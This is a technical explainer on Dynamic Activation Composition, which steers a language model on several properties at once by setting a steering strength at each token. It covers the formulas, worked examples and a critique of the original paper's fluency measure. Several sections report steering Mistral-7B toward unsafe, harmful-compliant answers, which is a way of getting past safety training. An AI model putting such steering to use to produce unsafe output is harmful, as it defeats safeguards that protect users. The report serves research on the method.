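# Dynamic Activation Composition: steering a language model on several properties at once

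## What is activation steering, and why does its strength matter?

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. It does not change the model's trained parameters or require extra instructions in the prompt. An engineer computes a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents some property of text, such as being informal or in Italian. The engineer then multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's internal state as the model generates an answer.

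Dynamic Activation Composition is a version of activation steering that steers several properties in the same answer. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim proposed it in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in Miami in November 2024. Its distinctive feature is a rule that recalculates the steering strength for each property at every token.

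### From prompt to next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given sequence it outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{s_{t'}}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, and the result is the next-token distribution. Software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of $M$ tokens takes $M$ generation steps.

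The scores come out of a stack of layers. The model first converts each token into a vector, and every layer then adds something to that vector; the running total is the residual stream. Part of each layer's contribution comes from its attention heads, which work in parallel and bring information from earlier tokens into the current position. The rest comes from a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. For layer $l$ with heads $h$:

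$$X^{mid} = X^{l-1} + \sum_h Attn^{l,h}(X^{l-1}), \qquad X^l = X^{mid} + MLP^l(X^{mid})$$

Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations. A final matrix converts the last layer's vector into a score for each possible next token, so changing an activation at any layer can shift the next-token distribution.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, with more of the concept meaning further along the direction. If this is right, adding a vector is a sensible way to make such a change. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) found that simple addition was the most popular way of steering. They also note that the hypothesis has its critics.

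### Making a steering vector and adding it

Scalena and colleagues start from pairs of prompts. Each prompt contains four worked question-answer examples and then a fifth question with no answer. In the positive prompt the answers show the property; in the negative prompt they show its opposite or lack it:

$$p^{+} = \langle (q_1, a_1^{+}), \dots, (q_4, a_4^{+}), q_5 \rangle, \qquad p^{-} = \langle (q_1, a_1^{-}), \dots, (q_4, a_4^{-}), q_5 \rangle$$

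For Italian, the questions are in English in both prompts, and only the language of the answers differs. The formality prompts also have matching questions. The safe and unsafe prompts have different questions, so subtraction may pick up some difference in subject matter as well as in safety.

The model $f$ processes a prompt, and the researchers record the output of every attention head in every layer at the last token position. They do this for 30 pairs and average, which should wash out whatever is peculiar to individual questions. With $K = 30$, the positive average at generation step $i$ is

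$$\bar{v}_i^{+} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(p^{k+}, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens that precede step $i$. The negative average $\bar{v}_i^{-}$ comes from the negative prompts in the same way, and the steering vector is the difference:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{v}_i^{+} - \bar{v}_i^{-}$$

Each token position $i$ in the answer has its own $\Delta_i$, because the activations that mark a property when the answer is about to begin may differ from those that mark it ten words in.

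At the time of use the examples disappear. The model receives a single question, and at step $i$ each head's output gets its own slice of the vector:

$$Attn_i^{l,h} \leftarrow Attn_i^{l,h} + \alpha\, \Delta_i^{l,h}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ is 0, the model runs unsteered. At 1, each head's output shifts by the average difference between its outputs on the positive and negative prompts. A negative value steers the model away from the property.

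The recipe derives from Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Their method needed only one pair of short prompts. In one example, they subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the resulting vector by a constant, and added it to the residual stream at one layer, starting at the first token of the prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They searched for the best layer and constant, usually trying constants between 3 and 20.

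A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The method again adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, but now at every token after the user's prompt, always with the same multiplier. Scalena and colleagues also subtract and average, but they add the resulting vectors at all heads in all layers.

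Strengths therefore can't be compared across methods by the multiplier alone, because the effect also depends on the length of the vector and the number of places it is added. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at strength 10 was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. By their rough estimate, about 90% of the resulting residual stream came from the steering vector, yet the model still wrote coherent, very angry text.

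### Too little and too much

Steering leaves the text unchanged when its strength is too low and makes the text incoherent when it is too high. When Turner and colleagues raised a vector about weddings to strength 100, the model kept returning to weddings, but in broken sentences. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because human readers and GPT-4 both judged that larger ones degraded the text. They suspected that steering every token contributed to this, and suggested that adding the vector at fewer, better-chosen tokens might have a stronger effect for the same loss of quality.

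Steering can damage text well before it turns to gibberish. Researchers usually measure this damage with perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model; fluent text tends to score low. *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*, a later text of the Activation Addition work, withdraws an earlier claim to state-of-the-art results and tests the "Love" minus "Hate" vector as a way to reduce toxicity. Its figures suggest that a strength that is tolerable in one context can do too much damage for too little benefit in another. On a standard set of prompts, strength 3 cut toxicity by 20% and raised perplexity from 16.0 to 20.4. On the /pol/ dataset, the same vector at the same strength cut toxicity by only 6% and raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0.

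Why should this be so? Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give the first theoretical account, for a deliberately simple model. Its vocabulary splits into separate concepts, each context contains tokens of one concept only, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of averages, as above. Give each token $z$ a number $M(z)$: its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after contexts that do not. Under these assumptions, steering amounts to reweighting the original probabilities:

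$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ favours tokens with a high $M(z)$. But the probabilities must sum to one, so a token gains only while its $M(z)$ is above the current average, and that average climbs as $\alpha$ grows. Most tokens therefore become more likely at first, then less likely. Only those with the highest $M(z)$ keep gaining, and their combined probability approaches one. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, which leaves a "sweet spot", a range of strengths where the concept is favoured but the distribution has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The probability of the concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve.

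The cost has a formula too. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next (perplexity is its exponential). Near $\alpha = 0$ its increase under steering is approximately

$$\Delta CE(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 \alpha^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $M(z)$ among the tokens the model would predict, averaged over contexts. There is no term in plain $\alpha$, so no direction of steering comes free, but a small dose is cheap. Doubling it quadruples the cost. For a full transformer, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved what happens at the far end: as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the output depends on the steering vector alone and the prompt drops out entirely.

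Real contexts mix concepts, and real concepts are not simple lists of words, so the conclusions here depend heavily on tests with actual models. The rise-and-fall pattern and the U-shaped cost both appeared in eleven language models. The S-curve was less regular because punctuation marks dominated the output at some strengths. These experiments steered the residual stream one layer at a time. The general shapes probably carry over to steering all heads in all layers, but particular values of $\alpha$ do not.

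The position of each peak also depends on the context, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues see as a reason to adjust the strength for each prompt. The same reasoning applies within a single answer, since each new token changes the context for the next.

### Several properties at once

Steering a second property means choosing a second strength, and there is little reason to expect the two to match. For example, in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, myopia (preferring a smaller reward now), wealth seeking and political sycophancy. They searched for the best strength for each behaviour separately, and at layer 10 it ranged from 0.5 for agreeableness to 10 for myopia.

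They then merged the five vectors into one and added it at a single layer. They tried sums and means, with and without the individually tuned strengths, adding and subtracting, for eight combinations in all. It mostly failed. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector tended to make the model less opposed to immigration, and subtracting it had the reverse effect, which is backwards. In some combinations the model gave almost the same answer to every question. (The sycophancy vector had hardly worked even alone, so merging is not to blame for that one.)

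Simple geometry accounts for at least some of this. Suppose vectors $\Delta^A$ and $\Delta^B$ meet at an angle $\theta$. Adding both moves the activations along the direction of $\Delta^A$ by

$$\alpha_A \lVert \Delta^A \rVert + \alpha_B \lVert \Delta^B \rVert \cos\theta$$

Unless steering vectors A and B are at right angles, the strength of B also changes how far the model is steered along A. B can reinforce, cancel or reverse the effect of A.

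Van der Weij and colleagues got better results by putting each behaviour's vector into a different layer, from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth seeking then responded about as well as when each was steered alone, and general prediction accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points at moderate strength. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration remained weak and erratic. The experiment used one overall strength for all five vectors, and van der Weij and colleagues expected separate strengths to work better.

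The same problem could affect Dynamic Activation Composition, which adds all its vectors to the same heads and so, arithmetically, adds one merged vector. Wehner and colleagues list it among the methods that add everything at once, an approach they associate with interference and lower text quality. But its properties, such as language and safety, may overlap less than five social attitudes do, and the proportions of its mixture can change from one token to the next. Later papers still report problems with steering several properties at once. In *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) motivate their method by the failure of existing ones on conflicting goals, such as being helpful and avoiding toxicity. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues object to both the interference and the need to tune each attribute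 separately.

### Three preset schedules

Once the strength can vary over an answer, $\alpha$ becomes a sequence $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_M$, and someone has to choose its shape. Scalena and colleagues knew of no earlier work on which shape is best. They compared three simple ones, shown here with an example of five tokens and a top strength of 2:

| Schedule | Strength at step $i$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
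| Start | $\alpha_i = val$ if $i = 1$, otherwise $0$ | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fixed | $\alpha_i = c$ at every step | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Dim | $\alpha_i = val_{max}\left(1 - \frac{i-1}{M-1}\right)$ | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 |

Start and Fixed come from earlier studies. Start steers only the first token, on the assumption that if this token is in Italian, the model will continue in Italian by itself. Fixed keeps adding the vector at full strength, which may overshoot because after a dozen Italian words the text already favours more Italian. Scalena and colleagues devised Dim to allow for this. It begins at the same strength as Fixed and then weakens, adding half as much in total over the answer.

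Dim requires a length $M$ in advance, and its steering strength declines in the same way whether the answer turns Italian at the second word or the twentieth. Each schedule also needs a starting strength for each property, which must again be tuned. Dynamic Activation Composition instead calculates every $\alpha_i$ during generation, from how far the steering vector would move the next-token distribution at that step.

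## How does Dynamic Activation Composition set the strength at each token?

Before each token, Dynamic Activation Composition (Dyn for short) tries steering the model strongly and measures how much its predictions change. Dyn then steers that token strongly if the predictions changed a lot, and little or not at all if they barely changed. Scalena and colleagues got the idea from their tests of Dim, which suggested that text loses fluency when steering continues after the property is present. They adapted their measure from research on how language models use context, which compares a model's predictions with and without extra text in the input. Dyn instead compares predictions with and without a steering vector.

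### The procedure

Suppose the model has written part of its answer, and Dyn has to set the strength of one property for token $i$.

1. Run the model without steering on the question and the answer so far. This gives a next-token distribution $p_i^{\varnothing}$.
2. Run it on the same text with the property's steering vector added at strength 2, the probe strength. This gives a second distribution, $p_i^{\Delta}$.
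3. Go down each distribution from the likeliest token and keep tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p_{top}$.
4. Pool the tokens kept from the two distributions into one set, $Q_i$.
5. Drop every token outside $Q_i$ and rescale both distributions so that each sums to one again. Call the results $\tilde{p}_i^{\varnothing}$ and $\tilde{p}_i^{\Delta}$.
6. Compute the KL divergence between them.
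7. Use that number as the strength, or use 2 if the number is larger:

$$\alpha_i = \min\left(KL(\tilde{p}_i^{\varnothing} \,\|\, \tilde{p}_i^{\Delta}),\ 2\right)$$

The model then runs with the vector at strength $\alpha_i$, writes its token, and the procedure starts again for the next one.

KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $R$:

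$$KL(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{R(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, never negative, and has no upper limit. A value of 2 means that steering makes the tokens the unsteered model would choose about 7.4 times less likely on geometric average ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The order of the distributions matters because the first one supplies the weights for this average. Dyn puts the unsteered distribution first, so the tokens the model favoured before steering count most.

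Step 3 comes from nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. The paper's formula for this step is slightly wrong because it keeps a token only if the running total, including that token, is at most $p_{top}$. If the top token has probability 0.70 and $p_{top}$ is 0.5, the set is empty, and if both runs give empty sets, there is nothing to compare. In the paper's prose, the condition is "at least" $p_{top}$, which is how nucleus sampling works. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also describes Dyn's sets this way.

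### A worked example

This example uses the request "Name two types of desert biomes", with Italian as the property and $p_{top} = 0.5$. The probabilities are invented, and each row shows only the two most likely tokens.

| Answer so far | Unsteered | Steered at strength 2 | KL | $\alpha_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "Two" 0.70, "Due" 0.05 | "Two" 0.05, "Due" 0.80 | 2.40 | 2 |
| "Due" | "to" 0.60, "tipi" 0.20 | "to" 0.25, "tipi" 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
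| "Due tipi di biomi desertici sono il" | "deserto" 0.80, "bioma" 0.15 | "deserto" 0.60, "bioma" 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

At the first token, "Two" alone passes the threshold in the unsteered run and "Due" alone passes it in the steered run, so $Q_i$ contains both. Their probabilities sum to 0.75 without steering and 0.85 with it, which gives

$$\frac{0.70}{0.75}\ln\frac{0.70/0.75}{0.05/0.85} + \frac{0.05}{0.75}\ln\frac{0.05/0.75}{0.80/0.85} \approx 2.58 - 0.18 = 2.40$$

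The cap reduces this to 2.

"Due" is Italian for "two", but it is also an English word, and the unsteered model is more likely to continue with "Due to". The two runs' predictions still differ, so some steering remains. By the third row, the answer is clearly Italian. Both runs give "deserto" more than half the probability, so it is the only member of $Q_i$. After rescaling, it has probability one in both distributions, and the KL divergence is zero. Steering lowered the probability of "deserto" from 0.80 to 0.60, but with this $p_{top}$ the change doesn't affect the divergence.

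It would count at a higher $p_{top}$. At 0.9, "bioma" joins the set in the third row and the strength becomes 0.11. But a higher $p_{top}$ can also weaken the response to a large shift. Suppose that in the second row a comma has probability 0.15 in both runs. At 0.9 the comma enters the calculation, and because steering doesn't change its probability, it lowers the KL divergence from 0.40 to 0.34. Scalena and colleagues describe this dilution but attribute it to tokens with negligible probability in both runs. A few such tokens would hardly affect the sum, so the dilution likely comes from tokens that steering doesn't affect, like the comma.

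Because the strength depends on the predictions, Dyn can delay strong steering until it is needed. One of the paper's Italian answers is a list of fruit that starts with "Mango", which is the same word in Italian and English. Dim would steer most strongly at that word, while Dyn can keep the strength low until the Italian and English words differ.

### Combining several properties

With two properties, Dyn makes two probe runs, one for each steering vector, and gets two strengths. The paper writes out the rule for one property only. The natural extension is to scale each vector by its own strength and add them all to the output of each attention head:

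$$Attn_i^{l,h} \leftarrow Attn_i^{l,h} + \alpha_i^{A}\,\Delta_i^{A,l,h} + \alpha_i^{B}\,\Delta_i^{B,l,h}$$

Once the text is in Italian, the language vector may drop to almost nothing while the other stays strong.

However, Dyn compares each probe run with the unsteered model, not with a model already receiving the other vector, so the strengths don't reflect how the properties interact. For example, if the properties are Italian and informality and the next word is a greeting, "Ciao" satisfies both. We can reuse the first row of the table, with "Hello" for "Two" and "Ciao" for "Due", and assume that each vector alone produces the same shift. Each vector then gets a strength of 2, so the model receives twice the steering applied in either probe run. One vector alone would make "Ciao" 16 times as likely as "Hello". If the effects add up as they do in the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues,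 the two together make it more than 3,000 times as likely. Dyn caps the strength for each property separately but doesn't limit the total.

Two vectors that point in opposite directions might both get the maximum strength and largely cancel out. Dyn responds to this only indirectly, when the next probe runs process the text generated under the combined steering, and the same conflict may occur again at the next token.

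Other methods account for interactions between properties when training their classifiers. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* describes a system that steers several personality traits. The system retrains the classifiers behind its steering vectors on activations that the earlier traits have already modified, so that each new vector fits with the previous ones. Oozeer and colleagues replace the separate vectors with a single non-linear classifier for all the attributes and use its gradients to decide which way to move the activations.

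### Why should a KL divergence be a strength?

The rule is a heuristic. There is no mathematical reason why a KL divergence of 0.40 between two distributions should mean multiplying the steering vector by 0.40. Scalena and colleagues justify the rule intuitively, on the grounds that it gives strong steering where steering would make a difference and almost none where it wouldn't.

The second row of the example shows how this can go wrong. Without steering, "to" is three times as likely as "tipi". At strength 2, "tipi" is 2.2 times as likely as "to". If the logarithm of this ratio changes in a straight line with strength, as it does in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, "tipi" overtakes "to" at a strength of about 1.16. Dyn applies 0.40, which leaves "to" about twice as likely, and the answer probably continues in English. (In the actual experiment, Dyn did produce "Due tipi di biomi desertici"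 for this request, so the real probabilities were presumably kinder than the invented ones.)

If a weak steering vector barely changes the predictions at strength 2, the KL divergence is small and Dyn turns the strength down, whereas an engineer tuning by hand would turn it up. Dyn responds to a KL divergence near zero in the same way whether the text already has the property, the next token would be the same either way, or the vector doesn't work.

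Scalena and colleagues say Dyn's key advantage is that it can steer any property "out-of-the-box", without careful tuning of $\alpha$ beforehand. Dyn does remove the need to choose a separate strength for every property, but someone still has to choose the probe strength, the cap and $p_{top}$, which affect every property at once. Zhu and Zhu treat the probe strength and the cap as a single setting, which they also leave at 2. Using one value for both makes some sense, because Dyn then never gives a vector more strength than it has just tried.

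For small shifts in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the probe strength from 2 to 4 would roughly quadruple $\alpha_i$ wherever the cap doesn't apply. The length of the steering vector matters for the same reason. Halving it and changing nothing else would reduce $\alpha_i$ to about a quarter, and the push on the activations (strength times length) to about an eighth. A probe strength of 2 is therefore sensible only for vectors of roughly the right size.

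The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms. This report uses natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine-learning software. Base-2 logarithms would make every KL divergence 44% larger, which would also increase the strengths.

### The computing cost

Ordinary steering runs the model once per token. Dyn appears to need an unsteered run, a probe run for each property and a final run with the chosen strengths. That would be three runs per token for one property and four for two. This count follows from the formulas, and the paper reports no timings. Zhu and Zhu also note that the rule requires extra runs.

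The delay can be less than four times as long, because the unsteered run and the probe runs don't depend on one another. A computer with enough spare capacity can do them in parallel, and only the final run has to wait for their results. An implementation could also skip the final run when every strength is exactly zero, because the unsteered run has already produced the right distribution. This could happen often when $p_{top}$ is low.

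Memory use may also rise. A model generating text normally stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. Steered and unsteered runs produce different intermediate results, so a strict implementation of the formulas would need a separate store for each kind of run. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also scales steering token by token but reports minimal computing overhead.

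### The same measure, used the other way round

A later method uses KL divergence to limit steering. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, steer AI agents that carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website or moving objects around a simulated house. They build steering vectors from an agent's successful and failed attempts at similar tasks. To choose the strength, they try several candidates and take the largest one that keeps the KL divergence within a limit $\epsilon$:

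$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : KL(P \,\|\, P_\alpha) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate strengths, $P$ is the unsteered distribution and $P_\alpha$ is the distribution at strength $\alpha$. Zhao and colleagues' rule does nearly the opposite of Scalena and colleagues' rule, although they credit the earlier rule and call their own a simplified version of it. The table below applies both rules to the desert example, with candidate strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and an invented limit of 0.5. The KL divergence covers both words in each row, and the values between 0 and 2 again follow Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model.

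| Next word | KL at strength 2 | Strength under Dyn | Largest strength with KL ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two" or "Due" | 2.40 | 2 | 1 |
| "to" or "tipi" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2 |
| "deserto" or "bioma" | 0.11 | 0 | 2 |

Dyn steers more when the shift is large, on the view that the text still lacks the property. Zhao and colleagues steer less, because they see a large shift as damage to a model that was working reasonably well.

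Each approach suits its purpose. Switching from English to Italian requires a drastic change in the predictions, which a tight limit would prevent. But an agent may need only a small correction, and a vector that drastically changes its predictions could easily make it worse. With the whole method, the average score of one model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 30.6 to 36.3 on four agent benchmarks, though this doesn't show how much the KL limit contributed.

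Zhao and colleagues also seem to set the strength only once, before the agent starts writing, whereas Dyn has to repeat its tests at every token. They report that testing strengths took 130 milliseconds, compared with 71 for processing the prompt, and that adding the vector afterwards caused no measurable delay.

Both rules can fail because neither checks whether the new predictions show the property. If steering at strength 2 turns the output into nonsense, the KL divergence will probably be large, and Dyn will steer strongly, restrained only by the cap. The limit would prevent this, but it allows the maximum strength wherever the predictions barely change, even where the text needs no steering.

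## How did it compare with fixed-strength steering?

In 2024, Scalena and colleagues found that Dyn usually gave the best balance between showing the wanted properties and keeping the text fluent. They compared it with Start, Fixed and Dim on one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they chose for its strength in several languages. Dyn's lead over a well-tuned constant strength was probably small, and it is hard to interpret because they measured fluency in an unusual way.

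### The tests

The experiments covered three kinds of property:

| Property | Source of examples | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese | Alpaca, a general set of questions and answers | langdetect, a program that estimates the probability of each language |
| Safe or unsafe | BeaverTails, questions that invite harmful answers, with a safe and an unsafe answer to each | Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to detect unsafe content |
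| Formal or informal | GYAFC (English) and XFORMAL (Italian and French), the same sentences in both styles | A multilingual formality classifier |

Scalena and colleagues drew 500 items from each source. For the language tests, they translated the answers with the translation model NLLB. Conditioning accuracy is the probability the scorer assigns to the wanted property. Llama Guard 2 works mainly in English, so they translated answers in other languages back into English before scoring them for safety.

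The test used far fewer than 500 answers. An appendix mentions 30 forward passes for the evaluation, each with four example questions and a final one for the model to answer. This most likely means 30 answers per setting. If each answer either passes or fails and half of them pass, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. Pooling several languages narrows the margin, but small differences between schedules could still be due to chance. The steering vectors also came from 30 pairs of prompts, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the test questions were different.

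Some of the scores in the paper's examples are wrong. The formality classifier labelled "Wanna go get ice cream? Or sumthin?" as formal, and langdetect labelled a Chinese answer as Korean.

### What does the fluency measure capture?

The perplexity of a text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<t})\right)$$

The obvious way to test a steered answer for fluency is to compute its perplexity under an unsteered model. A perplexity of 10 means the model assigns the answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of one in ten.

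Scalena and colleagues did something else. They took the perplexity in the ICL baseline and subtracted it from the perplexity of "the same generation" under the steered model. The natural reading is that both terms score one text, the answer $y^{ICL}$ that the ICL baseline wrote:

$$\Delta PPL_{ICL} = PPL(y^{ICL};\ \text{steered, question alone}) - PPL(y^{ICL};\ \text{unsteered, with examples})$$

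On this reading, the steered model's own answer doesn't enter the calculation at all.

In one of the paper's examples, the reported perplexity must have been measured on a text other than the model's own output. With the Italian vector at strength −1, the model wrote fluent English that began "A desert biome is a dry and hot environment", yet its $\Delta PPL_{ICL}$ was 196,606.76. Adding back the ICL baseline's perplexity of 1.24 gives 196,608. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so its most likely next token always has a probability of at least 1 in 32,000. If the model always picks that token, as the paper's appendix describes, the perplexity of its own output can't exceed 32,000. The text measured was most likely the baseline's Italian answer, since steering away from Italian would make that answer extremely improbable.

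$\Delta PPL_{ICL}$ therefore mixes fluency with conditioning. A low value means that the steered model would be fairly likely to write the baseline's answer, and that likelihood depends on the answer's language, style, content and wording. At strength 0.5, for example, the Italian vector was too weak, and the model answered in good English and scored 7.51. At strength 4, it answered in broken Italian ("Deserto, il piùo, il piùo'") but had a lower, and so better, score of 3.85. The measure can miss this kind of breakdown because it scores each token of the baseline's answer after the baseline's own well-formed words, so the steered model's errors never accumulate.

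The baseline's answer may also lack the wanted property. Scalena and colleagues allowed for this by averaging the measure only over questions where the baseline's answer showed the property strongly. But this rule would exclude two of their published examples, because the baseline's answer was safe in the unsafe example and formal in the informal one. In these cases, a rising score partly reflects movement away from an answer that the steering was supposed to avoid. In the unsafe example, the best score, 0.47, came from strength −1, which steers towards safety.

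Another problem with the formality tests is that the ICL prompt contains an instruction to change the style of the sentences, while the steered model receives the sentence alone. Given "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you", the ICL baseline rewrote the sentence in formal English, but the unsteered model responded to it as a request, with "I'd be happy to ask them". Some of the high formality scores may come from this mismatch rather than steering. A score for the unsteered model on the same text would help separate the two, but the examples don't include one.

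Scalena and colleagues call the measure imperfect but argue that it detects steering that disrupts the output relative to the ICL baseline. They acknowledge that human ratings would make the evaluation more reliable.

### One property at a time

The first experiments steered one property at a time, at strengths from −1 to 4. Start mostly failed to change the language. In the desert example, the Italian vector produced "Due" as the first token, but the model continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Start did switch the same answer to French and Spanish at strength 1.5. It also did well on safety and formality, but the unsteered model was already mostly safe and formal.

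Fixed-strength steering was much more effective. Accuracy generally rose with strength, and a low strength was enough for safety, formality and the three Romance languages. But high strengths made the text incoherent. At strength 4, the formal vector produced "Upon having having having having having having the occasion", which the classifier still labelled formal.

The best strength depended on the property:

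- Strength 1 was enough for safe answers and the Romance languages, with almost no increase in $\Delta PPL_{ICL}$.
- Chinese and unsafe answers needed more. The unsteered model gave unsafe answers about 20% of the time, and unsafe answers became the majority only at strengths above 1.
- For formal and informal text, even weak steering gave high values of $\Delta PPL_{ICL}$, although the missing instruction may account for some of this.

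A negative strength could also reverse the unsafe and formal vectors. Languages don't have opposites in the same sense, and negative strengths on the language vectors gave very high perplexities.

Dim preserved most of Fixed's effect and had a lower $\Delta PPL_{ICL}$ at the same starting strength. This was the result that suggested Dyn. But because Dim adds only half as much steering in total, a fairer comparison is between Dim and Fixed at half the starting strength. The published examples allow this comparison, with Dyn alongside at $p_{top} = 0.5$. Each row gives $\Delta PPL_{ICL}$ for a single prompt:

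| Property | Fixed, 1 | Fixed, 2 | Fixed, 4 | Dim, 2 | Dim, 4 | Dyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.13 | 0.54 | 3.85 | 1.21 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| French | 2.32 | 1.65 | 7.48 | 1.46 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Spanish | 3.45 | 2.32 | – | 2.77 | – | 3.26 |
| Chinese | 18.05 | 6.17 | – | 8.86 | – | 18.05 |
| Safe | 0.36 | 1.48 | 207.75 | 0.70 | 5.81 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe | 1.85 | 5.74 | 133.52 | 3.49 | 20.90 | 1.31 |
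| Formal | 36.77 | 55.02 | 1,750.77 | 38.02 | 402.77 | 21.90 |
| Informal | 11.46 | 16.21 | 332.71 | 14.34 | 100.71 | 3.12 |

(The paper's main text gives higher figures for some of the Italian answers, apparently because it omits the subtraction. Its 5.09 for the garbled answer is 3.85 plus 1.24.)

Fixed at strength 2 scores better than Dim at 4 in all six rows that have both figures, and Fixed at 1 beats Dim at 2 in five rows out of eight. So in these examples, Dim's advantage seems to come more from less total steering than from better timing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model also suggests this. If the harm grows with the square of the strength, steering that declines linearly to zero does about a third more harm than the same total spread evenly.

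Dyn most clearly succeeds at avoiding very bad scores. On the unsafe prompt, Fixed's score rises from 1.85 at strength 1 to 133.52 at strength 4, while Dyn scores 1.31 (lower is better). Dyn's answer was unsafe, as intended, and every Fixed or Dim setting that also produced an unsafe answer scored worse. Dyn used the same settings in all eight rows. Compared with Fixed at strength 1, it scores better in four rows, the same in two and worse in two.

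A well-chosen constant strength could match or beat Dyn, though. Fixed at strength 2 scores better than Dyn in all four languages, and the gap in Chinese is large (6.17 against 18.05). The measure may favour Fixed here. When the baseline's answer is in the target language, continued steering can make that answer more probable, so the measure does not reward reducing the strength, as Dyn does. On the informal prompt, Fixed at 0.5 scores 2.99 and Dyn 3.12, and both answers begin "They wanna go with ya?"

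Single prompts can't show which method is better on average. But a single answer can skew the averages, because perplexity has no upper limit. If the paper used ordinary means over 30 answers, the one formal answer with a perplexity of 1,750.77 would add about 58 to the average by itself.

### Two properties at once

In the main comparison, Scalena and colleagues steered the model toward a chosen language and, at the same time, toward either unsafe or informal text. Dyn gave the best trade-off between accuracy and $\Delta PPL_{ICL}$ in most cases. The results are shown in bar charts without printed values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. But the researchers write that the steering methods in general achieved good conditioning on both properties with minimal increases in perplexity, so Dyn had little room to improve on them.

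Steering had a clearer advantage over prompting, because it combined both properties. The ICL baseline's output was mostly in the right language but did not reflect the second property, even though its prompt contained four examples with both properties and an instruction in the target language.

Scalena and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2 for each property, apparently on the same questions as the final comparison. Every schedule other than Dyn then used the strengths that had worked best, which were 1 for language, 1.5 for unsafe and 1 for informal. That makes Dyn's result more impressive than a win over arbitrary strengths would be.

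However, 1 was the lowest strength they tried in these tests, so a lower one may have worked even better. This is unlikely for language, because at 0.5 the desert answer stayed in English for all four language vectors. It is quite possible for informality, because Fixed at 0.5 did slightly better than Dyn in the single-property example. The comparison may therefore have used an informal vector that was too strong in Fixed and Dim.

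The fluency results also come from a small, selective sample. $\Delta PPL_{ICL}$ counted a question only if the ICL baseline's answer showed both properties, and most of the baseline's answers lacked the second one. The paper doesn't report how many questions remained. If a fifth of the answers qualified, for example, that would leave six of the 30 questions in each language. The remaining questions were probably easier than the rest, because a few examples were enough to produce both properties. The accuracy scores apparently cover all the questions, so the trade-off compares accuracy and fluency on different samples, and Dyn's fluency on the harder questions is unknown.

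### When did Dyn steer?

Dyn's strengths were high for the first few tokens and then fell sharply towards zero. The language strength dropped once the answer contained a few complete words in the target language, and the strength for unsafe text dropped once the model started to comply with the request. After that, Dyn steered only sparsely, with some increases at words closely related to the property. Scalena and colleagues concluded that even Dim was probably steering too much in the middle of an answer.

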